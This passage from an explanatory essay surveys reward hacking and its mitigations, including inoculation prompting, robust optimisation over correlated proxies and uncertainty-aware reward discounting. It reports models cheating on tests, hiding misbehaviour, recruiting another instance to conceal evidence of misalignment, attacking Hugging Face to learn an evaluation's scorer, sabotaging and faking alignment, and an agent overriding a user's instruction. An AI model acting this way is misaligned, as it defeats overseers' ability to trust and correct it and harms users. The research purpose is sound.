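The cheating alone doesn't show that the model had inferred what METR wanted. METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so some cases may involve confusion about what was allowed. But confusion probably doesn't explain every case, because METR observed the model concealing misbehaviour, and the incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts to get another instance of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. A model that hides what it has done can presumably predict that somebody would object.

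In its June 2025 report on reward hacking, the organisation asked models that had cheated whether their behaviour matched what the user intended, and they said it did not. The models may not have been computing this while they cheated, since a model could work out the user's intention only when asked, but the answer does show that they had the knowledge needed to do so.

The same gap appeared on a larger scale in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, and that agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

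GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more about a later model that cheated much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. This complicates any attempt to fix the problem by penalising the cheating that people find. The penalty is also part of the proxy reward, and a model can avoid it either by doing what the designers intended or by hiding that it hasn't.

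### The user's prompt as a proxy

A trained model works from a second proxy whenever someone gives it a task. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, treat the user's intention as the true reward and the prompt as the proxy. The prompt leaves out some of the user's requirements, constraints she assumed, and alternatives she rejected without writing down why, so an agent can follow it exactly and still produce something she would not have accepted.

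For example, if she asks for the highest possible test coverage, meaning tests that run as much of the code as possible, an agent can write tests that run every line and check nothing. If she asks it to make a program fast, it can produce fast code that is impossible to maintain. These requests work well when a human programmer makes an ordinary effort to meet them, much as scoring points in CoastRunners usually went along with racing well. The paper's experiments concern a detector for cheating in recorded agent runs, so they don't test this account of prompts. Belenky and colleagues suggest that researchers could also use collections of such runs to ask, for each exploit, what the task had left unspecified that made the exploit the best response to its wording.

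A pragmatic reading of a prompt is often easy. Suppose 95 percent of people who bring an agent a failing test want working code, and they all say "make the test pass". The other 5 percent only need the test to pass and would accept a rewritten test. Of these, 80 percent say so explicitly, because they know the request is unusual, and the rest also say "make the test pass". After that plain request, the probability that the user wants working code is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2), or about 0.99. The prior alone gives 0.95, and the probability rises to 0.99 because most users who would accept a rewritten test would have said so.

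The prior helps much less with things only she knows. If her team stopped using a software library last year after it lost data, and the prompt doesn't mention this, general knowledge of what people want won't reveal it. The agent would have to find a record of the decision or ask her.

### Changing what a training example implies

Developers can also keep a flawed training signal and change the instructions that go with it. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues did this in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. Before training, they added to each prompt an instruction asking for the bad behaviour in the example. They then tested the model without that instruction.

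In their main example, the model learned from Python solutions that returned a fixed answer to pass the one test shown in the prompt. The added instruction was that the code should pass that test and fail on all other inputs. The researchers counted a new solution as correct only if it also passed two hidden tests.

| Training data | What the added instruction asked for or stated | Effect at test time |
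|---|---|---|
| Code that passes only the visible test | Code that works only on that test | More correct solutions, less reward hacking |
| Restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambiance goes with a high rating | Higher ratings for reviews that mention ambiance | Recovered most of the lost accuracy with the best wording |
| Maths answers that praise a user who is always right | That the user's solution is correct | Less agreement with wrong answers for most wordings |
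| Persuasive but abusive replies from an online forum | A mean or harassing reply | Lower harassment scores for four of five wordings |

With two of the four coding instructions, the model wrote more correct solutions after training than before, even though every training example was a hack. The researchers think it still learned useful things from the hacks, such as Python syntax and how to follow instructions. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write in C#, worked much worse, so a difference between the training and test prompts doesn't explain the result alone.

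The method can be sensitive to wording. In the maths task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually protected better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. In the fifth, the original model did not follow the instructions, so the researchers could not use its behaviour before training to choose among them.

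Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, independently developed the same technique and looked more closely at why it works. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals, so it had learned one of the two habits even though every example contained both.

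Tan and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the effect for three sets of training data, one of which contained only odd tastes in art, music and literature. They suggest that the model infers bad intent from the examples and shifts its general character to match, and that the shift is smaller when the instruction already accounts for that intent.

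As an example of explaining away, suppose the assistant in the examples has a prior probability of 0.1 of being malicious. A malicious assistant writes insecure code 90 percent of the time and an ordinary one 1 percent of the time. One insecure answer then raises the probability of malice to 0.91. If the prompt instead asks for insecure code and both kinds of assistant comply 90 percent of the time, the same answer leaves the probability at 0.1.

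The researchers did not show that a model performs this calculation. Their experiments support a more mechanical description, in which the instruction makes the examples less surprising, so training on them changes the model as a whole less.

Inoculation resembles inverse reward design, though neither paper on inoculation makes the comparison in its main account. The robot could learn nothing about lava from Alice's proxy because she would have written the same proxy whatever lava was worth. In the calculation above, the insecure code is not evidence about the assistant's character because either kind of assistant would have written it when asked. In both cases, the context in which somebody produced a signal limits what can be inferred from it. But inverse reward design infers what the designer wants, whereas inoculation affects what kind of assistant the model becomes, without making the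 model try to find out what anyone intended.

Inoculation also has limits. Developers have to know about the bad behaviour in advance to describe it. In two of the six models Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to misbehave when prompted to. Their preliminary experiments suggest that the protection weakens with longer training. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in an inoculated model, even though that prompt had not appeared in training and does not ask for hostility.

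*Conditional misalignment* (2026) confirms that the problem can remain hidden. It tested GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction and found misaligned answers under several other system prompts, including harmless ones. A standard evaluation that used only the default prompt would have missed this. Developers hoped the instruction would stop the model from learning to behave badly, but it may instead teach the model when to do so.

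Both 2025 papers on inoculation used supervised fine-tuning, in which the examples are fixed. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own examples and can discover new exploits. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training in which those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and in other settings it also attempted sabotage and pretended to share its trainers' aims. When the training prompts described reward hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour mostly did not appear.

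So the same exploit, earning the same reward, affected the model differently depending on what the model had been told about it. This is good evidence that context changes what a model learns from a reward. Changing the context did not solve reward hacking, though, because the model kept exploiting its training environments.

### Training against every sufficiently correlated reward

Another approach changes the training objective to account for uncertainty about the proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (April 2026) starts from Laidlaw's definition, in which the proxy and the true reward are correlated within a range of reference behaviour, and assumes that this correlation is some number r. Many reward functions meet this condition, and the method trains the policy to do as well as possible under whichever of them gives it the lowest reward.

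The paper derives a formula for that worst case. If we rescale the proxy so that it has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference behaviour, the policy should maximise

r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)

Here P is the policy's average proxy score, and D measures how far its behaviour is from the reference behaviour. For a single choice, D is the sum of (policy's share)² / (reference share) over all the options, minus 1. D becomes very large if the policy often chooses an option that was rare in the reference behaviour. The paper proves that, if the true reward is in the set, the policy's average true reward exceeds that of the reference behaviour by at least the formula's value, measured in standard deviations of the true reward.

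Suppose a model's reference behaviour on a coding task is to fix the bug 49 percent of the time, fail 50 percent of the time and rewrite the test 1 percent of the time. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes and 0 if it fails. The true reward is 1 only when the model fixes the bug, and 0 otherwise. The two rewards have a correlation of 0.98.

| New policy | Rate of passing the test | Guaranteed gain | Actual gain |
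|---|---|---|---|
| Always fixes the bug | 100% | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| Always rewrites the test | 100% | -0.98 | -0.98 |
| Fixes the bug 98%, rewrites the test 2% | 100% | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Ordinary training on the proxy does not favor any of these policies over the others. The robust method strongly rejects the second, because rewriting the test was so rare that the correlation provides little information about its true value.

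However, it ranks the third policy above the first. A correlation of 0.98 is also compatible with a true reward under which rewriting the test is better than fixing the bug, so the method keeps both in the same proportion as among the reference model's passing attempts. This stops a rare exploit from spreading but doesn't identify it as an exploit.

The guarantee also depends on the right value of r. If the reference model had fixed the bug 10 percent of the time and rewritten the test 40 percent of the time, the true correlation would be 0.33. A developer who still assumed 0.98 would expect a gain of 0.98 from the policy the method selects, but would get 0.33.

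If the reference behaviour never includes some action, the worst-case reward for that action can be arbitrarily low, so the policy has to avoid it, however good it might be. The robot that avoided a pot of gold just as it avoided lava had a similar problem, and evidence about the unfamiliar option would be a remedy here too.

The paper tested the method in five environments based on practical problems and compared it with Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier approach, which penalises departures from the reference behaviour but optimises one fixed proxy. The new method had better worst-case returns in every environment. It also had higher average rewards and less variation across a wide range of correlations. The worst-case result is less surprising than the average, since the method trains for the worst case. A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which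 lets developers see which weights would do the most damage.

### Discounting rewards where estimates disagree

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) also tries to stop a policy from relying on untrustworthy rewards, but uses disagreement to find them. The agent trains several networks, each from a different random starting point, to estimate the long-term value of each action. If their estimates differ, the agent probably has too little experience of that action. Several annotators also score the action, and differences between their scores suggest that the objective itself is unclear. The method reduces the weight of an action's reward as either kind of disagreement grows, and two adjustable numbers set how strongly each kind counts.

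Suppose three annotators give one action scores of 8, 8 and 8 and another action scores of 12, 10 and 2. Both actions average 8, so an agent that used only the average would treat them alike. The second set has a standard deviation of 5.3, so the method would discount that action and prefer the first.

Singha reports up to 93.6 percent fewer incidents of reward hacking than with standard methods, in tests on grid worlds and simulated walking and hopping robots. The paper compares the method with nine others. With random noise of 10 to 30 percent in the annotations, the method's safety violations stayed near zero, while those of the other methods rose steadily. The paper presents the method as a remedy for problems with human feedback, but the annotators in these tests were simulated and the tests did not involve a language model.

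The method assumes that the proxy's errors are limited where disagreement is low, which seems reasonable for random mistakes but not for shared ones. If a polished, wrong answer fools all three annotators, they may each give it 10, and the method will treat that score as fully reliable. The value networks have a related weakness because they all learn from the same proxy. Once an agent has used an exploit many times, they are all likely to assign it a high value. Early in training, their disagreement might keep the agent from exploring the exploit, but it can't reveal that the reward is wrong.

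### What a capable model's knowledge could add

The correlated-proxy and discounting methods use very little of a language model's knowledge. They would discount the reward for rewriting a test because doing so is unusual or because people disagree about it, whereas a capable model could recognise that almost nobody who writes a test wants the agent to change it.

The strongest reason to expect more from inference with language models than with the earlier robots is that a language model can propose intentions no designer wrote down and has learned which ones are common. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot considered only weighted sums of features, and the kitchen robots chose from a few recipes somebody had listed for them. A language model may therefore supply the prior that the earlier methods lacked, though the experiments above did not test this.

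Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a way to think about how useful such a prior would be. They consider an agent that pursues a fixed proxy reward based only on outcomes, and ask how much information that proxy must contain about the true reward. A k-bit message can convey at most k bits, so a designer's answers to 1,000 questions about which of two fixed outcomes is better convey at most 1,000 bits. Under the paper's conditions, a safe objective for a capable enough agent would need to contain an impractically large amount of information.

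In their model, the danger comes from competence. In their example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would probably fall over, while a superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary reward could rearrange the world to get it. An agent with intermediate ability can do better than either, and they prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount leads to valuable outcomes.

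A good prior reduces how much information the designer has to provide. Picking out one of 1,024 equally likely objectives takes 10 bits, but only two bits if general knowledge of people has already narrowed the list to four. Applying this to language models is an interpretation, and it does not refute Marklund and colleagues' result, which also covers rewards learned from data. A reward that a model inferred with the help of its prior and then pursued as fixed would still be a proxy. It would contain more information about what people want, but perhaps not enough for a very capable agent.

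METR's evidence suggests a more immediate difficulty, that a model can know what people want and do something else. A better prior helps the model infer what the user meant but doesn't make it act on that inference. Developers would have to reward it for doing so, and the person or system judging whether it had would be another imperfect grader, though possibly a better one. A judge that assesses whether the user would accept a solution can catch a rewritten test that a checking program would pass.

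A model that does act on its inferences creates a different risk, because it may follow a wrong inference instead of an explicit instruction. Suppose a user tells an agent not to change a test, and the agent infers that the test contains a mistake she would want corrected. Correcting it gains 1 if the agent is right and loses 10 if she had a reason for her instruction. The agent should make the change only if its probability of being right is above 10/11, or about 0.91. If it estimates that probability at 0.95 but such inferences are right only 70 percent of the time, it calculates an expected gain of 0.45 but actually loses 2.3 on average.

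The robots that misjudged how people act made errors of this kind, and a fluent model could make them in more situations because it can find a plausible reason for almost any departure from its instructions. The user's instruction is also evidence of her intention, especially strong evidence when she has mentioned the action the agent is considering. An agent could infer what she left out without asking, but check with her before acting against what she said. In this case, a question that loses her 0.1 would be worth asking even at the agent's overconfident estimate, since it avoids a 5 percent chance of losing 10.
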